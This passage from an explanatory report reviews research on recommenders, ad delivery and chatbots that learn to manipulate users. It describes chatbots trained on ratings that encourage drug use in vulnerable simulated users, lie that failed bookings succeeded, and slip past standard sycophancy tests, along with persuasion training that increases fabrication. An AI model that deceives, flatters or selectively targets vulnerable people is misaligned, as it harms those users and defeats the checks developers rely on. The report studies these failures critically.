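These ads also reached people unevenly. Ali and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone sees the same number of ads and 1 if a single person sees them all. It was 0.48 for everyday products, 0.62 for the category with gambling and alcohol, and 0.67 for the apparently banned ads. Some of that difference may be chance, because a category with only a couple of ads per participant will look uneven even if the ads are distributed at random.

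Ali and colleagues tried to separate the platform's influence from the advertisers' by looking at the roughly one-fifth of ads for which every American adult was eligible. Among these, the share of problematic ads, including scams, clickbait, and ads for banned or sensitive products, was 7.7 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones. The advertisers had not targeted these ads by age, so Facebook's delivery software probably produced most of the gap.

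The pattern was different for gambling and drugs. Older participants did not see a clearly higher share of ads in the category that includes gambling and alcohol, with or without advertiser targeting. Among untargeted ads, apparently banned products made up about 1.3% of what young white men without a degree saw, and the share was 0.6 percentage points lower for women. Delivery software may therefore have roughly halved women's exposure to that category, though the estimate is imprecise and the category mixes different products.

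Gambling and alcohol advertisers also did more of the targeting themselves. The median eligible audience for ads in their category was about 50 million people, compared with 118 million for everyday products. As many as a quarter of these ads used "lookalike" audiences, in which an advertiser supplies a list of people and Facebook finds others who resemble them. If a betting company supplied a list of its most profitable customers, it could reach more people with gambling problems without describing them.

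The pattern in the invented city therefore remains plausible for gambling ads, but unobserved. Ali and colleagues recorded their participants' age, gender, race and education, but we can't tell from those traits whether betting ads went mostly to people trying to stop gambling. The panel was also small, and the data excluded what people saw on their phones. Facebook may have changed its delivery software since 2022.

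### Why exposure does not prove that use rose

A log of ads proves that people were exposed to them, but not that the ads made them buy more of the product. Self-selection weakens surveys of tobacco promotion, and it is a worse problem here because ad delivery systems target people already likely to use the product.

In the invented city, simply comparing people who saw the betting ad with those who did not could be very misleading. This example leaves out the occasional gamblers and assumes that all 2,000 people trying to stop saw the ad, along with 4,500 of those who rarely gamble. Over the next month, one in ten of the people trying to stop and one in a thousand of those who rarely gamble make a deposit, whether or not they saw the ad. About 205 of the 6,500 people who saw the ad then make a deposit, compared with about 86 of the 85,500 who did not. The odds ratio is about 32, even though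 the ad had no effect on anyone.

A platform could avoid this error by withholding all vaping ads from a random group of eligible adults and later comparing the share of each group that vaped. If 5.2% of those who could see the ads vaped, and 5.0% of those who could not, the persuasive effect would be 0.2 percentage points. Among ten million people, even that small effect would mean 20,000 more users. The browser logs of Ali and colleagues cannot be used to estimate this effect, because their participants were not randomly assigned to see or not see the ads.

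### From predicting tastes to changing them

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos people see, may change people's tastes as well as find the right viewers. The discussion so far has assumed that those tastes stay fixed. Whether changing them would improve a system's performance on its objective depends on how far into the future that objective counts results.

Suppose a cookery video produces 0.6 points of engagement from a user and a vaping video produces 0.4. Cookery videos don't change the user's tastes, but each vaping video raises the engagement from the next one by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. A system that maximises engagement with the next video will show cookery. Over ten videos, cookery produces 6 points. Vaping produces 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 from the first five videos and 0.9 from each of the other five, for a total of 7.5. A system that maximises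 total engagement over ten videos will therefore show vaping from the start, even though the user initially prefers cookery.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It may change what each user likes, or drive away the users who are hard to predict. Both would be examples of "auto-induced distributional shift", the paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs.

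A system with such an opportunity may not learn to use it. If training rewards only the immediate result, the system should not learn to give up clicks now for easier predictions later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether an extra layer of training, called population-based training, could undo this protection. In this method, many copies of a system learn in parallel, and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. A copy that has already made its surroundings more favourable will score well at the next comparison, so its behaviour spreads even though each copy was trained only on immediate results.

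The first test of this used a very simple game. On each turn, a program could either take a reward now or give some of it up to earn more on the next turn. The programs were supposed to maximise only the present reward. They almost always took it after ordinary training, but often gave some of it up after population-based training with a large population.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it also changed users' interests faster and to a greater extent. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users so that seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. The experiment shows that a change in training method can make a recommender exploit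 users whose interests are easily changed, but it doesn't measure how easily real users' interests change.

The researchers also tried moving each program between copies of its environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This remedy worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained with reinforcement learning to raise engagement over a long period, a method companies increasingly use. The simulation represented each user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, and engagement was higher the better the two lists matched. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that were easier for the recommender to satisfy. Some tastes also made users' choices less random, so shifting users toward those tastes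 could raise engagement.

The long-term recommender drove users toward one narrow set of tastes. A short-sighted version, which maximised only immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree, so the effect did not depend on planning ahead. Total engagement was 7.49 for the long-term version and 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same selections by the tastes users had started with, the short-sighted version fell to 1.99 and the long-term one to −0.08, meaning that its users were getting almost nothing they would originally have wanted.

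Some changes of taste are welcome, so freezing everyone's preferences would be a poor solution. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimated how tastes would have developed if users had received random recommendations, and penalised the long-term system for straying too far from either benchmark. Its score by users' original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might well refuse to accept it.

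These users were all simulated too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much such harmful influence occurs in practice.

### Steering people in a laboratory game

Experiments with human participants offer a better test of whether a machine can learn to steer choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their system in three steps:

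1. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a game, until it could predict a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train another system, the adversary, against this model of a player. The adversary scored points whenever the model did what the researchers wanted. Practising on a model let it make far more attempts than would have been feasible with people.
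3. They set the trained adversary against new human players, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if they won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make players prefer one target square, but it had to assign the same number of rewards, 25, to each square in total.

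The adversary got around this rule by timing the rewards. Someone who has just won several times on the left, the target side, will probably choose left again, so that is a good time to place a reward on the right, where they won't see it. If a player switched to the right, the adversary briefly placed more rewards on the left. Players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards.

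Another game required players to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It placed more of the rare ones toward the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert. In each of the ten rounds of the last game, which involved trust, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make both sides' earnings equal.

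| Game | People in the training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target 70% of the time |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per player, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust | 232 | 209 with the profit-seeking version, 155 with the fair one | The profit-seeking version earned more, and the fair version left a smaller gap in earnings |

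The profit-seeking adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It found this strategy of building trust and then exploiting it without being programmed to, because the strategy earned more from the model of a player. The fair version shows the same method can also steer people toward a result many of them would welcome.

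Success depended on a good model of people. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then simulated it against their model of human players, the simulated players chose the target option only 58% of the time.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game with the squares and launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice could influence people more effectively than general psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reported the results and found that the approach using mathematical models was the most successful. But sophisticated methods may have only a modest advantage. In *Behind RaCaS*, the designers of one entry describe its idea as very simple. It made rewards on the target follow a regular, predictable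 pattern, and it led players to choose the target 69.8% of the time, in a competition with 3,521 participants. Dezfouli's adversary achieved almost the same rate, 70%, although the two tests used different groups of people.

Preferring one square to another is very different from deciding to take a drug. Players received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiley face, and had no reason to care which square they chose. They had no prior opinion of the squares, no friends to warn them and no risk to their health. The adversary also controlled every consequence of their choices, whereas a person who tries a drug learns from its effects on the body as well as from what a seller does. No one followed the players afterwards, so it is unknown whether the preference lasted even a day.

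Gambling apps are a closer match because an operator sees every bet and can decide when to offer a bonus, much as the adversary decided when to place a reward. Where the law requires random game results, the operator cannot time the wins, but it could still learn, for example, that a free bet works best just after a customer has tried to leave.

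## Chatbots trained to win approval, sales or attention

A recommender system selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new message for each user and can adjust it after every reply. A chatbot trained to win approval can learn to encourage harmful behaviour without being told to. In one experiment, such a chatbot advised a simulated recovering methamphetamine user to take the drug again. Nearly all the users in this research are simulated. A later experiment had chatbots compete for sales, votes and likes. Their encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose only slightly, and with a different simulated audience it did not rise on average. The closest real case is a flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it.

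### Why training for approval can reward manipulation

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning on ratings from paid reviewers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies are also interested in ratings from their own users because these are free, fit the commercial interest in satisfaction and engagement, and could help a chatbot adapt to individual tastes.

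A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a reply when they rated it. People usually like accurate and useful replies, so training on ratings often improves a chatbot. But suppose a man who quit smoking two months ago asks whether one cigarette at a party would matter. The chatbot could warn him that a single cigarette may restart the habit, or tell him he has earned it. He may well prefer the reassurance that evening and regret it later, but the training data will include only the rating he gave that evening.

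Training can make a chatbot more indulgent without an engineer writing any indulgent replies. The chatbot's answers vary at random, so some are slightly more indulgent than others. If those earn slightly better ratings, training makes them more common, and the next round of answers varies around a more indulgent average. After enough rounds, the chatbot may give advice that it would almost never have given at the start.

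Williams and colleagues list several reasons why users' ratings can be a poor guide. Users may prefer agreement to correction, or rate a reply before its consequences appear. They often cannot see what the chatbot did on their behalf. A few may deliberately reward harmful replies. The researchers call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means.

### A training loop with simulated users

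To test whether a chatbot would learn to exploit such users, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They repeated the following cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The model replied to simulated users. Another model had written each user's opening message and, in some settings, a personal background.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
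3. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They retrained the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely, and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling, theft or drugs. At first, the researchers made every user give better ratings when the model supported the temptation. The model had behaved well before training, but within a few training cycles it was encouraging users to give in. This shows how quickly training on ratings can undo a model's earlier safety training. It is not evidence of what real patients like, because the researchers built the reward for bad advice into the simulation.

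The methamphetamine case comes from a later version, in which one user in ten was gameable. The simulated user owned a restaurant, had been off the drug for three days and could barely stay awake at work. He had some left in his car and asked whether a small amount would help him through the week. His profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. The model mistakenly called him a taxi driver and told him that he clearly needed the drug, would lose everything without his job, and should feel proud of knowing what he needed.

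The researchers then changed only his character traits, making him willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family. This time, the model praised his three days without the drug and challenged the idea that he needed it for work.

Before each of these replies, the model wrote private notes about its reasons. In the harmful case, the notes included the aim to validate the man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Williams and colleagues are cautious about reading this as the plan to manipulate him that it appears to be. They had used what they call a very extreme prompt, which pressed the model to keep questioning its own motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces a reply. In most cases the notes justified harmful advice as good for the user.

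The advice setting is more relevant to how people start. These users had no strong desire to do anything harmful, but were wondering, for example, whether to try smoking, gamble online or neglect their medication. After the chatbot replied, another model estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the software randomly chose whether they did, with that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore earn better ratings by making the harmful act more likely.

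The chatbot learned from ratings alone to leave out the downsides, and the share of users who went ahead rose greatly. The imagined companion app used the same tactic when it praised a stimulant without ever mentioning dependence, though in that case the app's maker stood to earn a commission.

In a third setting, the chatbot tried to book flights, hotels or tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not check the booking, so the chatbot learned to lie and say it had succeeded.

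### How the chatbot singled out vulnerable users

Most people would disapprove of a therapist who recommended methamphetamine, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of "gameable" users, those who reward harmful advice, to as little as 2% in the therapy setting. The other users gave better ratings to sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% while still treating almost everyone else properly.

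An invented example shows why an honest majority does not prevent this. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users are independent and 2 are dependent on the chatbot, and that they rate its advice as follows:

| What the chatbot does | Rating from independent users | Rating from dependent users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful impulses | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
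| Encourages only the dependent users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's average rating, but encouraging only the dependent users produces the highest average. A developer watching that average would see a small improvement, from 7.92 to 8.02, and might welcome it. Similarly, the betting advertisement in the earlier example reached people trying to stop gambling without anyone deciding to target them.

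The experiment made the vulnerable users easy to find, because their profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. To test whether the result depended on this, the researchers ran further versions in which half the users were vulnerable. In one, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had users described as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

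Subtler clues made targeting harder but not impossible. When the profiles were removed and the opening messages differed only slightly, the chatbot had difficulty telling users apart after one message but could do so after two. When the opening messages were identical, its only clue was how users responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of those conversations with gameable users and 20% with the rest. Imperfect targeting can therefore also harm people who would have preferred honest advice.

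This kind of targeted behaviour is hard to detect with general tests, because a test will trigger it only if it includes users who resemble the vulnerable ones. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users had been gameable during training, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

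Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For instance, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures and began to talk users out of their trips instead.

### What the simulated users can establish

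These results depend on simulated users, which were language models following the researchers' instructions. The advice setting is particularly artificial because harmful acts consistently led to better ratings. A real person who skips their medication might feel worse by the next day and blame the chatbot. A good rating is more plausible after taking a stimulant, which may feel good for an evening and cause harm later.

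Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic, but say they wanted to find out whether manipulation could emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. The 2% result strengthens this reply, because it depends on only a small minority of real users rewarding harmful advice. However, a real company would have far messier evidence about who those users were, and would probably combine their ratings with other training signals.

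Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, for reasons of cost and ethics. They cite research by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. They consider this a conservative test because a model usually knows nothing about a paid reviewer, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves. Wen's research supports the general mechanism, but in settings where much less was at stake.

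Model size matters less than one might expect. The same harmful behaviours appeared in three versions of Gemma 2, another family of models. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over three times as many as the main model, but it is still small compared with leading chatbots.

The experiments provide little evidence about slow manipulation because most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They suspect that better training methods would change this. So far, the results show that a chatbot can learn to give bad advice to a receptive user, but not that it can learn to persuade a reluctant user gradually over several weeks.

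### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to beat a competitor at persuading an audience, rather than to win one user's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source material. A separate model played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom read two competing messages and chose one.

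The researchers compared two training methods:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to produce more like the winner.
- **Text feedback** does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member wrote about the two messages. A shopper's comment that a pitch seemed vague, for example, carries more information than a lost sale.

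El and Zou tried both methods on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used another model to check the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the share of messages flagged, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Content flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
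| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

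Disinformation and populist language also increased in both models' campaign statements. Llama's social media posts were the exception, containing less disinformation after training with either method.

The relative figures make some of these changes sound larger than they were. Qwen's 16.3% increase in unsafe encouragement was a rise from 1.60% to 1.86% of messages, or about 3 more in every 1,000. Even that difference is uncertain, because three runs of the check on the untrained model gave rates from 1.37% to 1.95%, a range that includes the trained model's average.

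The check for unsafe encouragement was also the least reliable of the five. In a small validation exercise, it missed 4 of the 10 messages that human reviewers considered unsafe. Its definition covered violence, trespassing, dangerous stunts and law-breaking, so a flagged post may have had nothing to do with drugs. The disinformation check flagged any number that wasn't in the source, so a slightly altered death toll counted the same as an invented statistic.

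El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose, by 18.0% on average, and so did populist language, but unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7% on average. They acknowledge that the amount of unsafe encouragement depends on how they describe the audience. Their evidence that competition makes sales pitches less honest is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it makes models encourage dangerous behaviour.

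The paper's summary can also mislead because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and these figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama its 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is a rise in the share of contests won, from 50% to about 56%. Every simulated shopper had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment could not show whether better pitches would make people buy more overall.

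The researchers respond to doubts about simulation mainly with a test on real people. Participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama model and the other by the version trained with text feedback, and chose the pitch that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

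This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make sales writing more appealing to humans. It's less clear that dishonesty made the pitches more appealing, because the check flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresentation. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people, so the result is less certain than it appears. El and Zou also did not test the social media posts, where the unsafe encouragement occurred, on people.

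El and Zou also defend simulated audiences on the grounds that AI assistants may soon do much of people's shopping, so a model trained to persuade other models would be working in the conditions it had trained for. That may prove true for products such as headphones, but drug use still requires a person to take the drug. They accept that real users might reduce the problem, because people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for inventing facts.

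### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and regretted the result. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement on the episode.

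OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

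OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but this risk came from the model trying to please ordinary users.

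By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day. In its earlier statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user ratings were good.

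This episode resembles the simulations in important respects. The training rewarded approval, the usual tests missed the problem, and users' ratings were part of the reason nobody stopped it. But the use of ratings in training was only one of several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company published no figures on how often the model gave dangerous advice or whether anyone acted on it. The lawsuit over Samuel Nelson's fatal overdose (covered in a later section) concerns what a chatbot told one user.

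The flattery was also noticeable enough for OpenAI to respond within days. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, as in the therapy experiment, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

Williams and colleagues mention earlier cases that may involve the same mechanism. In one, a man died by suicide in 2023 after talking with a chatbot from CHAI Research, a company that had published a paper on training chatbots for engagement. The chatbot's behaviour in screenshots of the conversation resembled what Williams and colleagues saw in their experiments. They suggest only that such training could have contributed, and a handful of well-known tragedies is too few to establish whether engagement training makes them more common.

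### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have since found related behaviour in newer models, although none of the following studies exactly repeats either experiment. In the closest, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to argue for the prosecution in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A simulated juror gave its probability of convicting after each argument, and the model's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims relatively easy to identify.

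When a juror's belief started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Fabrication rose from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they played a nutritionist advising a patient, a role they had not been trained on. That test involved only 28 cases, but it suggests that fabrication learned in one kind of persuasion can spread to health advice.

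Wei and colleagues found that invented evidence and logical argument both tended to accompany larger shifts in belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate, because training also made the models worse at recognising their own false claims. The best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics with a penalty for manipulative ones, and adding a few examples of honest argument.

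The juror was again a language model, and the trained models adopted phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Few human jurors would find that persuasive, so some of the gain may have come from exploiting the simulated juror.

Other results are less clear. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulations that included training for financial gain. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the deception rate rose by only 2 percentage points after 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward a business goal, and the change was not statistically clear. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps on a different task, and either difference might explain why their models changed much more.

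A company can also simply instruct a chatbot to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The researchers always told the model to promote the option it had not recommended when it had no goal. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so.

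Jiang and colleagues measured this targeting by comparing customers who disclosed a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Among the nine open-source models, the hidden goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was extremely tight than for those who said it was not an issue. The gap for anxious customers was 6.7 points. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were treated no worse than those with family and friends, and those who said they knew little were treated slightly better than those who said they had some knowledge.

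GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models in the study, pushed the company's option in no more than 2.1% of its replies, even when the instructions offered it points for success. Other models could presumably learn to push it as rarely. But unlike a seller's instructions, training changes the model itself, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether GPT-6.1-sol would stay honest after training that rewarded sales.

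## Chatbots against professional persuaders, and the effect on what people do

In typed conversation, current chatbots change people's political opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. They have also persuaded people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. But most of the change in opinion fades within months, and the size of a chatbot's effect on opinions has not predicted the size of its effect on behaviour. Opinion experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot could get people to start taking a drug, which is far more expensive and risky than signing a petition.

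### A contest with expert humans

Until recently, chatbots seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between language models and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Results varied widely between studies, and some of the models were versions of GPT-3, which is old. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. Only one comparison measured what people did, and the others measured attitudes or intentions.

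Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much more skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through a website that pays research participants.

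In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly connected them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. They exchanged two to ten rounds of messages, typically over about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers adjusted for participants' initial views when calculating the persuasive effect.

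The three groups of human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them a strong reason to try hard. The selected laypeople were the best performers in a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for everyone to argue about and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

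| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none clearly beat the AI.

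The conditions favoured the AI, though. To stop people from secretly using a chatbot, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing until their partner had replied. A fundraiser who could paste in prepared answers would have been faster. Everyone also had to persuade a stranger in writing, so canvassers could not use their voice or manner.

### What happened when the AI slowed down

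Inexperience against such an opponent probably does not fully explain why the debaters lost, because the AI still led by 4.1 points after 43 of them had trained for another experiment. They spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages containing more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

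Coaching also could not make the debaters write as fast as the AI. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore tested an AI restricted to about the same reply time and message length as a debater. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

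This suggests that the AI won mainly because it could present more material. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Participants thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it. They also felt less understood by it, but that drop was only about half as large. Across the 13 human and AI groups in the first two experiments, groups that made more claims were also more persuasive, and the correlation was very strong.

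However, the number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The coaching results imply that debaters made only about five claims per conversation even after practising. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The researchers also changed speed and length together, so they cannot tell which mattered more.

It is also unclear why making many claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, they would not really be weighing the reasons, and the influence would be closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion.

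### Facts, personal details and accuracy

Several of the same researchers had already run a larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written.

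The researchers also gave the models different instructions. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible changed opinions by 8.3 points on average, and one told to focus on facts and evidence changed them by 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists have recommended, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the simple instruction.

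Personalisation, or fitting the argument to the individual, added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The model received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and political party. The result is good evidence that this kind of tailoring matters little in political arguments between strangers, though much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns it.

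It is weaker evidence about a companion app, because someone's age and party reveal much less than months of conversation about their loneliness or cravings. Personalising a message also differs from choosing whom to persuade, and that choice was the danger with the betting advertisement and with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. An average over ordinary participants would reveal little about that danger.

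Extra training had larger effects than personalisation. The researchers trained a separate model on past conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A seller would therefore not need access to one of the most advanced systems, or permission from the company that runs it.

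More persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of claims overall as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would change opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

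False claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Errors probably increased because a model gets more claims wrong when it produces many of them quickly.

But participants were bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied. An error about a safe dose could kill the person who believes it, whereas one about tax policy would do them little harm. The danger is the same even if the chatbot included the error by accident and would have been just as persuasive without it.

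### Petitions and donations

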